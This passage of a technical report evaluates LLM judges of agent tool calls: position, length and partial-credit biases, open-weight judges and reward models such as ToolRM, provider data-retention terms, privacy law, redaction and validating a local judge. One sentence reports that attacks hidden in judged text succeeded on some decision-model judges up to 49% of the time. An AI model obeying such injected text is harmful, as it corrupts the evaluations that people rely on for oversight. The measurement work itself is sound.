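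The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also discards any information in the judge's verdicts on more than half of the pairs. A second paper called *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of judge biases, found that swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately misleading pairs. Better judges are less sensitive to order, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* still recommends randomising it.

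Most judges of tool calls score one output at a time, which avoids bias from the order in which outputs are compared. The order of the tools in the prompt, or of the possible verdicts, could still affect their judgments. In Kohli's study, reversing the order of the three labels changed the jury's accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that the order of the verdicts matters little. The effect of position on judgments of tool calls has not been measured.

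### Length and style

*Judging the Judges* found that length bias depends on the model, whereas early work on LLM judges treated a preference for long answers as universal. When the researchers padded an answer without improving it, the Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost indifferent. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually chose the longer one. An instruction to prefer brevity could therefore reduce the bias in Gemini or Llama but worsen it in Claude.

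No study has measured this bias for tool calls, which leave less room for style than essays do. The bias could enter through redundant calls and optional arguments, which make a plan look thorough, or through the text around the calls. Both Confetti judges accepted the fluent description of Kingston when they had no gold call. All the failures that Mohammadi's step judge missed ended in a reply that sounded like a resolution. Neither case isolates the effect of style, because the content differed too.

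A developer can test for this bias by adding a harmless but useless lookup to some correct runs and comparing the judge's scores with and without it. If the developer only wants to know whether the calls were right, leaving the final reply out of the judge's prompt removes one source of the bias, but the judge then lacks the evidence it needs to catch an invented promise.

### Partial credit

Judges also differ in how often they give half marks. With the gold calls, at least one of the two judges gave 0.5 in about 95% of the disagreements that Verma and colleagues examined in detail. One judge rarely gave 0 when the other gave 1.

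To see how much these habits matter, they replaced every 0.5 with 0 or 1, whichever was closer to the program's score, and recalculated the match scores.

| Judge | Share of half marks | Match with half marks | Match after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
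| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

The new ranking is almost unrelated to the old one. GPT-OSS-20B rises from fifth place to first because the method counts every half mark as right. Verma and colleagues call this gain artificial, yet they advise practitioners to choose GPT-OSS-20B over QwQ-32B for pass/fail decisions. That advice doesn't follow, since a developer without gold calls has no program score to round towards.

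The developer has to decide in advance whether 0.5 means pass or fail, and that decision can matter more than the choice of judge. In the detailed comparison with Claude, GPT-OSS-20B gave full marks 68.5% of the time and half marks 28.3% of the time, so its pass rate on a single point would be 68.5% if 0.5 is a fail and 96.8% if it is a pass. For GPT-OSS-120B, the corresponding pass rates in its comparison with QwQ-32B were 81.5% and 97.0%.

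Asking for a plain yes or no avoids the rounding but hides the judge's uncertainty, as the Confetti prompt did. A better option is to define the half mark narrowly, for example as "right tool, but one optional argument is unsupported", and have a person review the calls that receive it.

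## How good open-weight judges are

An open-weight judge is a model that developers can download and run on their company's own machines. Laskar and colleagues found that their larger Qwen3 judges gave the same verdict as GPT-5 or Gemini-2.5-Pro about 80% to 85% of the time. That figure measures agreement with another model, not how often the verdicts are correct.

### Copying a judge and being right

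Suppose a proprietary judge and an open judge each pass or fail the same 100 calls, and someone knows the correct verdicts.

| | Open judge right | Open judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary judge right | 62 | 9 |
| Proprietary judge wrong | 6 | 23 |

Because there are only two possible verdicts, the judges agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. This happens on 62 + 23 = 85 calls, and the shared verdict is wrong on 23 of them (27%).

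If an open judge agrees with a proprietary judge on 85% of calls, their accuracies can differ by at most 15 points. So if the proprietary judge is right 80% of the time, the open judge could be right anywhere from 65% to 95% of the time. The agreement figure is therefore hard to use unless someone has also measured the proprietary judge's accuracy.

Copying the newest proprietary model can be a mistake. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), several models judged translations of written requirements into formal logic. A Llama model agreed best with people, and the most recent proprietary models were the worst judges, partly because the stricter judges marked down faithful paraphrases.

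The best direct comparison with people on tool calls comes from MM-ToolSandBox. The open Qwen 3.5-397B agreed with the expert majority about as well as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did, and Ma, Feng and colleagues report that it also ranked the agents in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95). But Qwen 3.5-397B is a very large model, and its prompt included the completion criteria and the database changes. Most evidence on smaller open judges comes from the simpler task of picking the right call out of two.

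### FC-RewardBench

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM built FC-RewardBench from 1,500 single-turn BFCL requests (*ToolRM*, 2025). Each item has the available tools, the gold call and a wrong call that a real model made. In one item, the wrong call sets `player_count` to 5 instead of 6. A judge succeeds if it prefers the gold call, so guessing scores 50%.

| Error in the wrong call | Pairs |
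|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 650 |
| Wrong function name | 403 |
| Wrong number of functions | 245 |
| Missing optional argument | 78 |
| Missing required argument | 45 |
| Wrong argument type | 43 |
| Unexpected argument | 21 |
| Wrong output format | 15 |

The team tested six general open-weight models as judges, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, and all six scored above 80%. Most of the eight reward models they tried, which were trained on people's preferences between texts, did worse. The 7B and 14B versions of the team's own specialised model, ToolRM, scored highest. Even the 1.5B version beat GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 80 times its size.

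Many of these pairs are easy. Two versions of a model with only 0.5 billion parameters produced 687 of the 1,500 wrong calls, and a schema check would catch at least 124 of the errors. Some of the calls marked wrong may be fine, such as those that leave out an optional argument whose default is the right value.

### How ToolRM learns from pairs

ToolRM reads the tools, the conversation and a proposed call, and returns a single number, the reward r, with no explanation. The IBM team built it from Qwen2.5 models by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs this number.

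To build the training data, the team had 11 open models attempt requests from public datasets that included gold calls. They kept the wrong attempts and paired each with its gold call, which gave 180,000 pairs. They also replaced function and argument names with random strings so that the models could not just reproduce calls they had seen in training.

Let r₊ be the reward for the right call and r₋ the reward for the wrong one. The model's implied probability that the right call is better, and the loss that training reduces, are:

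P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₊ − r₋))

loss = −ln P

If the right call gets a reward of 2 and the wrong one 0, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rewards are swapped, P is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore changes the model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 100 give the same loss as 2 and 0, and a reward means nothing on its own. The team added a small penalty, 0.01 × (r₊ + r₋)², which pulls the two rewards in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Zero might then work as a pass mark, but the team tested ToolRM only on ranking calls, not on passing or failing individual calls.

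The 14B ToolRM ranks candidate tool calls well. When it picked one of 32 calls that Qwen3-0.6B wrote for each request, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above what Qwen3-32B achieved with one attempt. Stronger generators gained less, and on multi-turn tasks some got worse. The accuracy of xLAM-2-8B, a model specialised in tool calls, fell from 67.0% to 61.6% on those tasks.

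ToolRM is also biased towards calling a tool. When it was used to pick among Qwen3-1.7B's responses, wrong argument values fell from 321 to 231, but calls made when no tool was suitable rose from 185 to 210. Only 10,000 of ToolRM's training pairs covered requests that no tool suited. A developer who uses ToolRM should probably check separately whether the agent was right to call a tool at all.

### Harder pairs

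Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) also named their judge ToolRM in *One Model to Critique Them All*. They found IBM's wrong calls too easy for strong judges and built a harder test, TRBench-BFCL, with 2,983 pairs, some of them from multi-turn tasks. The wrong responses come from seven strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each judge sees every pair in both orders and must be right both times.

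| Judge | All pairs | Multi-turn pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| The same model after training (ToolRM) | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 60.6% | 34.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 59.4% | 41.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 71.2% | 61.2% |

A trained 4B model beat every proprietary judge in the test. The result for InternLM2, a general reward model with no special training on tool calls, is harder to interpret because the test counts a judge as right only if it picks the better response in both orders. InternLM2 scores each response separately, so the order cannot affect it and guessing would score 50%. A judge that compares two responses would score only 25% by guessing. Claude was right in both orders on 64% of pairs, so with one random order it would have been right on between 64% and 82%, depending on how often its choice changed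 with the order. Claude may well be as good as InternLM2. The lack of a both-orders rule may partly explain why general judges beat most reward models in IBM's test, which showed each pair in one order only.

Li and colleagues' ToolRM reads two responses to a request, reasons in writing and names the better one. To build training pairs, the team had five models answer requests that had gold calls, and a program scored each response from 0 to 1, mainly by the share of arguments that matched. Any two responses to the same request could form a pair if their scores differed. The team then trained ToolRM by reinforcement learning, rewarding it with 1 for picking the higher-scoring response and 0 otherwise. Neither response in a pair has to be fully correct, so ToolRM learns to tell which call is better but not whether a call is good enough.

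The trained model's 14-point gain on pairs shrank in practical use. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, it did 1.3 points better than the untrained model at choosing among 16 responses. When the generator used the models' criticism to correct its responses, the trained model did 2.0 points better. Its criticism was also about a third as long, so it takes less compute to run.

### Why a single call is harder to judge

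When a judge has to pick the worse of two calls, the differences between them show where to look for the error. If one call sets `player_count` to 5 and the other sets it to 6, the judge only has to count the players. A judge that sees a single call has to check every argument and may miss the wrong count.

Li and colleagues first tried training a judge on single calls, with the program's scores as targets. The model learned to reproduce the spread of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls, and it did poorly on new kinds of tasks.

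A single verdict also requires a cutoff score, and the right cutoff varies greatly between judges. Ma and colleagues looked for the cutoff at which each judge would accept 80% of correct argument values on one benchmark. It was 0.631 for CLM, a small open judge, and 0.002 for Qwen3-8B. A developer who used the obvious cutoff of 0.5 with Qwen3-8B would have rejected far more correct values than intended.

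A rough calculation shows how much this can lower accuracy. Suppose a judge's scores for right and wrong calls follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart that the judge picks the right call in 80% of pairs. The table shows its accuracy on single calls with the best possible pass mark, when half the calls are right.

| Source of variation in the scores | Pairs | Single calls |
|---|---|---|
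| Differences between calls only | 80% | 72% |
| Differences between calls, plus equally large differences between requests | 80% | 66% |

The judge in the second row gives lower scores to every call for certain requests, perhaps because those requests are long. This bias cancels out when the judge compares two calls for the same request, but it distorts verdicts on single calls. Even a judge that is 72% accurate on both right and wrong calls would raise mostly false alarms if only one call in ten were wrong.

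Some evidence suggests that ToolRM's rewards can be compared across requests. Agarwal and colleagues at IBM used the 14B version to rank 16,000 training examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the top half. That model averaged 62.5% on six benchmarks, against 58.4% after training on a random half and 61.0% after training on all the examples. But training can work even when many examples are misjudged, and a developer who acts on single verdicts needs a more accurate judge than that.

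### When open judges fail

Prometheus-2 is an open model from 2024 built to grade text against a rubric. Verma and colleagues added it to AgentJudgeBench to test whether a specialised judge would do better than general models. They report that its match scores were 20 to 30 points below those of the six main judges. Averaged over the five generators, the gap ranges from 18 points on hard tasks without the gold calls to 26 points on easy tasks with them.

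The constant judge beat Prometheus-2 on every generator's outputs at every difficulty. For example, on hard tasks without the gold calls, Prometheus-2 scored 60.2% on Llama-3.3-70B's outputs, while the constant judge scored 84.5%. With the gold calls, the kappa between Prometheus-2 and the other judges was only 0.01 to 0.07. Prometheus-2 did worst on the structure of arguments and on coverage of the request, where fluent text doesn't indicate a correct output.

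The unfamiliar format, with four separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, may be part of the problem. M-Prometheus, a later family of text judges, did less badly at choosing between two responses. Its 14B version scored 56.3% on Li and colleagues' pairs, not far below GPT-4o's 59.0%.

Testing only whether a judge repeats its own scores can also mislead. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) ran Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B locally on 300 answers that GPT-2, a very small and old model, had written to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 three times. Llama gave an identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%.

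The two judges' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score of nine human raters. The raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low correlations. The judges correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with people, and both scored too generously, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by 10. These models are old and the answers were not tool calls, so the figures do not carry over directly. But a judge of tool calls can also repeat the same error, such as overlooking a wrong account number every time.

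### Decision models and other judges from late 2026

A new kind of judge, the decision model, appeared in 2026 and generates no text. It takes a situation and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option. The first was Jev, a proprietary model from TypeSafe AI. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that 346,009 requests cost under $10.

Open versions followed within months, including CLM (8 billion parameters) and Laya (421 million). *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared many of them on text benchmarks such as RewardBench and JudgeBench. Jev scored 88.3% overall. Six open models scored within sampling error of that, and the best reached 89.0%.

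*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that decision models do best when the evidence settles the question, and that Jev can stay confident when it has no relevant information. A judge that rules on refunds without having seen the refund policy is in that position. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs, which matters for tool calls because agent logs are often long. In the same paper, attacks hidden in the text being judged succeeded up to 49% of the time on some models and never on others.

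Ma and colleagues tested how well Jev, CLM and five general open models, the newest being Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether a single argument value in a tool call was correct. They set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. The table shows how many percentage points lower each judge's acceptance rate was for two other kinds of correct value than for correct values visible in the conversation.

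| Judge | Default values from the schema | Values cut from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (proprietary) | 20 | 59 |
| CLM | 32 | 67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 81 |

CLM did not do clearly worse than Jev, since the margins of error overlap in both columns. Ma and colleagues included no large proprietary language model, so the results cannot show whether GPT-6 or Claude would have the same problem.

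### What size buys

A larger judge is often only slightly better. On Li and colleagues' pairs, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3 points lower than the 235B model of the same series, while training the 4B model raised its score by 14 points. In AgentJudgeBench, the match scores of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on hard tasks without the gold calls differ by 0.2 points on average, although the prompt's default to full marks may hide a larger difference.

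A larger judge model cannot make up for evidence missing from its prompt. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues moved the source of a correct value into an earlier tool result, where truncation removed it from the judge's prompt, and left a wrong value in view. All four judges they tested, including Qwen3.8-27B, then did no better than chance. With the full history in the prompt, even Qwen3-8B separated right values from wrong ones almost perfectly. A developer with limited hardware may therefore gain more from a longer prompt than from a bigger model.

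Larger judges seem to do better when the evidence is misleading. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the history and added the passages containing them to the judge's prompt. CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B each accepted between 28 and 49 of these values, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted 2. Smaller judges apparently tend to accept a value because it appears in the history, even when it doesn't belong in the call. This matters for agents that handle several bookings or accounts at once, where a wrong identifier is usually a real one from another booking or account.

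### What specialisation and local labels buy

Specialised training gave the largest gains, but only when the models were trained on tool calls. Both ToolRM teams used public datasets, so a company can use their models without labelling anything. The gains are less certain on the company's own tools, and neither team tested how well its model judges a single call as pass or fail.

Human labels from the company's own traffic could help with that. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tuned four small open judges on 9,615 chatbot replies that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They left the models unchanged and trained only a "soft prompt", 32 vectors placed before the ordinary prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the soft prompt has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model.

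The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but suits ordered scales. Tuning improved agreement for every model on every scale. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three scales. That comparison favours Qwen, because the two GPT models were neither tuned nor given the detailed guideline that the human raters had used.

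Replacing a short rubric with the raters' full guideline raised Llama 3.1 8B's alpha on toxicity from −0.54 to 0.64, without any tuning. The negative score was partly due to the model reading the scale backwards. With tuning, alpha reached about 0.75. The same model flagged every clean run in Mohammadi's test, and a better prompt might have prevented some of those errors too. But on bias and personalisation, the full guideline helped some models and hurt others.

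Nobody has yet published such a test for tool calls, or shown how few labels would be enough. Three people rated each of the 9,615 replies, which is more work than most developers could pay for. With a few hundred labelled calls, it makes more sense to use some to improve the judge's written instructions and set its pass mark, and the rest to measure the result. Janusko and colleagues did not test whether a soft prompt works with a model it wasn't trained for, so a developer who replaces the judge should expect to tune and test again, and should keep the labels for that.

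## Keeping sensitive data in-house

The companies that most need a judge often have the most sensitive logs. Whether they can send those logs to an outside judge depends on what the logs contain, what the provider keeps and what the law requires.

### What a tool-call log contains

In this invented example, a bank customer asks an agent for the balance of a savings account. An earlier tool result lists the customer's accounts, and the agent then makes a call. The error resembles the one in Confetti's gold call for a savings balance.

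```
result: {"name": "Maria Lopez", "phone": "+1 503 555 0142",
         "accounts": [{"type": "checking", "number": "40718823"},
                      {"type": "savings",  "number": "40719956"}]}

call:   get_balance(account="40718823")
```

The call contains one account number. The tool result adds a name, a phone number and a second account. The call and result might contain a diagnosis or an insurance number at a clinic, or payment details at a shop. The tool schemas contain no customer data, but they describe the company's internal systems. A tool named `override_credit_limit`, with a list of approval levels, would interest a competitor or an attacker.

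The judge can detect that the agent picked the wrong account only if its prompt includes the account list. If an outside provider runs the judge, it may hold copies of that data in abuse-monitoring logs, saved conversations and caches. The judge's explanation may also repeat the account number, and the company stores that explanation in its evaluation database, which may be open to more staff than the banking system is.

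If the agent runs on a proprietary model, that model's provider has already processed the conversation. Using a judge from the same provider sends it another copy but doesn't share the data with anyone new. The simplest precaution against self-preference, however, is to use a judge from a different model family, which usually means sending the data to a second company. An open-weight judge from another family can be run in-house, so it offers the same precaution without sharing the data further.

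### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

None of the three trains on paid API data unless the customer agrees. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, developers can agree by joining its Contributor Tier, which gives them up to 50% off some models and lets Google use their data to improve its products.

Retention varies more. The OpenAI figures date from November 2026. The Anthropic figures come from its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the figures for Google's developer service come from Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* gives the rules for Google's cloud platform.

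| Service | What the provider keeps by default | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses, in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini API for developers | Prompts and responses, for abuse monitoring | 55 days |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts that look suspicious | Up to 90 days |
| GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Claude Fable and Mythos, on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

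OpenAI's Responses API also saves responses for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. In Gemini API projects created since 26 October 2026, Google also logs ordinary calls for the developer's own use, for up to 55 days by default.

All three companies offer some customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering. OpenAI requires approval for this and excludes its services for evaluations, batches of requests and uploaded files. A developer with 10,000 calls to judge would normally use those services, but has to send the calls as ordinary requests to get zero retention. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers, with written notice.

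Anthropic's batch service is likewise not covered by its zero-retention terms and keeps data for 29 days, according to *API and data retention*. Even with zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for up to two years. A fraud desk's logs could plausibly be flagged.

The largest exception is for Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which Anthropic requires 30-day retention on every platform. It does so because some misuse shows only across many sessions and accounts, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the new safeguards, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic began rolling this out in the fall of 2026, and in the meantime some eligible customers can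 use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications.

OpenAI is developing a similar system. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company commits to continue offering zero retention for its most advanced models, although it will still keep images that its software flags as possible child abuse.

Running a proprietary model through the company's own cloud account does not necessarily keep the data there. To use Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, a customer must let Google share prompts and responses with Anthropic. The May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allowed Google to store prompts and outputs for models it classes as "Advanced AI" outside the customer's account for up to 60 days, and to have people review them if necessary. Google's later documentation gives 30 days, so a customer should check which figure its contract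 contains.

Google's own models are easier to isolate. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from prompt logging for most Gemini models. But according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the developer also has to turn off caching, which otherwise keeps data for up to 24 hours, and one of the interfaces stores conversations unless storage is turned off in each request.

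### What the law requires

European data protection law allows a company to use an outside judge under certain conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), calls the company that decides how to use personal data the controller, and a firm that handles the data on its behalf a processor. Under Article 28, the controller may use only processors that give sufficient guarantees of protection. *A Practical Guide to Controller-Processor Contracts*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, adds that the two must sign a binding contract.

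Companies can base that contract on the standard clauses in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021). The processor also needs the controller's written authorisation before it passes data to another processor, according to the text in Fieldfisher's *Article 28*. This matters when a judge runs on one company's model and another company's cloud. Other parts of the GDPR require a legal basis for the processing, limit it to the data needed for its purpose, and set stricter conditions for health data and for transfers outside the EU.

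US rules for health data work in a similar way. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them ("business associates"). According to the law firm Hunton's summary of guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), these organisations may use a cloud service provided the cloud company signs a business associate agreement that limits how it may use the data and obliges it to protect them.

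OpenAI and Anthropic both sign such agreements for some of their services. Anthropic does not also require zero retention, but customers must keep patient data out of the formal schemas that constrain a model's output, because Anthropic caches these separately for up to 24 hours after their last use. A judge normally receives the schemas of the tools under test as ordinary text in its prompt, so the restriction mainly affects the schema for its own verdict.

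A company may still be unable to send its logs out. Anthropic developed its safeguards with more than 100 customers, and many said that each new data vendor means notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Some also work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents. The obstacle is therefore often contractual, and a lawyer should check which contracts apply before the company buys hardware.

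### The options compared

| Option | Who can receive the data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight judge on the company's own machines | The company's staff | The company has to run and secure it |
| Open-weight judge on rented servers | The staff and the server company | It still needs a data-processing contract |
| Proprietary judge with zero retention | The provider, briefly; flagged content for longer | The terms may exclude batches and the newest models |
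| Proprietary judge in the company's cloud account | The cloud company and sometimes the model's developer | The terms differ from model to model |
| Outside judge that sees redacted logs | The provider, for whatever the redaction missed | The judge may lose the evidence it needs |

Encrypting data on rented servers does not remove the need for a contract with the provider. The law firm ZwillGen (2016) says HHS treats a cloud company that stores encrypted health data as a business associate even if the company has no decryption key. A server that runs a judge has to decrypt the log anyway.

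### Redacting a call before judging it

The simplest redaction replaces every account number with the same word. In the bank example, this removes the error from view:

```
accounts: checking = ACCOUNT, savings = ACCOUNT
call:     get_balance(account="ACCOUNT")
```

The judge can see that the agent used some account number, but it can't tell which. Consistent placeholders, where each number gets its own label throughout the log, solve this problem:

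```
accounts: checking = ACCOUNT_1, savings = ACCOUNT_2
call:     get_balance(account="ACCOUNT_1")
```

Now the judge can see that the agent checked the wrong account. It can also detect an invented or mistyped number, which would become `ACCOUNT_3` and appear nowhere else in the log. The judge can't count an account number's digits, but a program can do that before redaction.

Replacing sensitive values with labels works only if the program recognises the same value every time. If the customer types "4071 9956" with a space, a program that doesn't ignore the space will treat it as a new number, and the number in the correct call will look invented. Names are harder, because "Maria", "Ms Lopez" and "M. Lopez" may all be one person. Values that the judge needs for calculations cannot be replaced with labels. Moving every date in a log by the same number of weeks preserves intervals and weekdays,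 but it can give the wrong result for rules about public holidays or the end of the month. A refund amount has to stay visible if the judge is to check a 10% restocking fee.

Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, measured how well redaction works for ordinary questions to a chatbot. They built 3,167 requests that mixed details the task needed with sensitive details it did not. For example, a peanut allergy matters in a request for hiking snacks but not in one for a file-renaming script. The methods they tested included Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds names, dates and similar items by type and replaces them.

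Presidio left at least one unneeded sensitive detail in 89.6% of general requests. On medical exam questions, it removed nearly all of the unneeded details and kept 95% of the essential ones, but GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 79.5% to 64.2%.

Huang and colleagues then trained a 3B model to rewrite each request, rewarding it for keeping essential details and penalizing any leak. GPT-4o answered the rewritten request, and a local model combined that answer with the original request. Leaks fell to 8.0% of general requests. Medical accuracy was 66.7% with the best of three local models and 41.2% with the weakest, so the rewriter beat Presidio only with a good enough local model.

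The 8.0% figure is also optimistic because it counts only details that survive word for word or in close paraphrase. When GPT-4o-mini also checked for subtler leaks, it found at least one leak in 68.4% of the trained model's rewrites and 86.2% of Presidio's. The most common kind in the trained model's rewrites was a combination of harmless-looking details that together could identify someone. Consistent placeholders carry the same risk because they link all the facts about `CUSTOMER_1`.

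Rewriting can also invent details, which is a worse problem for a judge than for a chatbot. Across the methods, 7.2% of rewrites contained a sensitive detail that was not in the original. One rewrite of a text about a child who had suddenly turned pale added that the child had a pet Chihuahua. In a tool-call log, an invented detail could make a wrong argument look justified.

These experiments did not involve tool calls, which are easier to redact in one respect. Their data sit in named fields, so a program can replace whatever is in `number` without guessing what it is. It can also drop fields that have no bearing on the call, such as the phone number in the bank example. But the judge needs nearly every value in the call itself, because it has to check them. Removing too much from the history can also cause errors, since the judges that Ma and colleagues tested rejected many correct values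 when the prompt no longer contained the source of those values.

Redacted data may still count as personal data under the GDPR, particularly while someone can link the placeholders back to real people. These rules may change. EU member states agreed a negotiating position on data protection reform in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifiers with codes. Negotiations on the final text were still to come.

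### Fixed versions, repeatable results and cost

Besides privacy, open weights let a company use the same version of a model for as long as it likes, so a change in the pass rate is more likely to come from the agent than from the judge. OpenAI lists dated versions of many of its proprietary models, such as GPT-5.5 from 23 April 2026, but it decides how long to offer them. A provider can also change its data terms. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 in June 2026, customers that needed zero retention had to stay on older Claude models or wait for an exception.

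A judge model can give different verdicts even when its weights stay the same. In Mohammadi's test, updating only the software that runs the model changed how many faulty runs the reply-only judge flagged. To compare results over time, a developer has to keep the software, settings and prompt the same, along with the model.

Self-hosting costs about the same each month however many calls the judge reads, while a provider charges by use. The volume at which the two cost the same is:

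calls per month = monthly cost of self-hosting / provider's price per call

Suppose self-hosting a judge costs $6,000 a month for hardware and part of an engineer's time. If a provider charges half a cent per call, self-hosting is cheaper above 1.2 million calls a month. If the judge has to read a long trajectory for each verdict and the provider charges five cents, self-hosting is cheaper above 120,000. These prices are illustrative, but for a team that judges a few thousand calls a month, a provider is probably cheaper.

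Privacy terms can raise the provider's price. Batch processing usually costs about half as much as ordinary requests, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer it with zero retention. OpenAI also charges 10% more for its recent models when data must stay in a chosen region. A company that needs both zero retention and regional storage could pay 2.2 times the batch price (1.10 / 0.50).

The hardware needed depends mainly on the size of the model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8B judge take up 16 GB of memory, those of a 32B judge 64 GB, and those of Qwen 3.5-397B, the open judge in MM-ToolSandBox, 794 GB. The 8B judge fits on one ordinary graphics card, while Qwen 3.5-397B needs a server with many expensive ones. Compressing each parameter to four bits cuts these figures to a quarter but may change some verdicts. Long prompts take up more memory, and a judge often needs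 the full history.

A local judge also creates security risks. The evaluation system holds a searchable collection of customer records, and the company has to provide the encryption, access controls and audit logs that a large provider would already have. The GDPR requires suitable protection whether or not the data leave the company. A small company with no security staff may well expose its customers to more risk by hosting a judge than by signing a good contract with an outside provider.

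### Validating a local judge

A company that cannot send its logs out cannot compare its judge with GPT-6 or Claude on real traffic. It can still measure the judge's errors by having its own staff label a sample. The labellers should already have permission to see the data, including the customer's record.

They should count errors separately for each tool, because an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. The counts below are invented.

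| Tool | Correct calls the judge passed | Wrong calls the judge caught | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 190 of 200 | 18 of 20 | 95% |
| Refund | 48 of 50 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| Both | 238 of 250 | 26 of 40 | 91% |

The judge is right on 91% of the sample but misses 12 of the 20 wrong refunds. With only 20 cases, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, and even 61% is too low for a tool that pays out money.

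Wrong calls are hard to collect. If 5% of refund calls are wrong, the staff would have to label about 400 to find 20. The company can get more wrong calls faster by planting errors in correct ones, for example by swapping in the customer's other account number. The results for planted and real errors should stay separate, since a judge may catch planted errors more often, as Mohammadi's judge did. If the sample contains extra refund calls, the company also has to weight each tool's results by that tool's share of real traffic before it corrects the overall pass rate.

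A company can still use a proprietary judge on logs that contain no customer data. It can fill a test copy of its systems with invented customers, let the agent work there, and have the local and proprietary judges mark the same calls. These logs still contain real schemas, so the company must be willing to show those to the provider. Where the judges disagree, staff can look for the kinds of call that the local judge gets wrong and label more real examples of them.

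The company can then decide for each tool whether to rely on the judge. Based on the counts above, it might let the judge evaluate order lookups and have a person review every refund.
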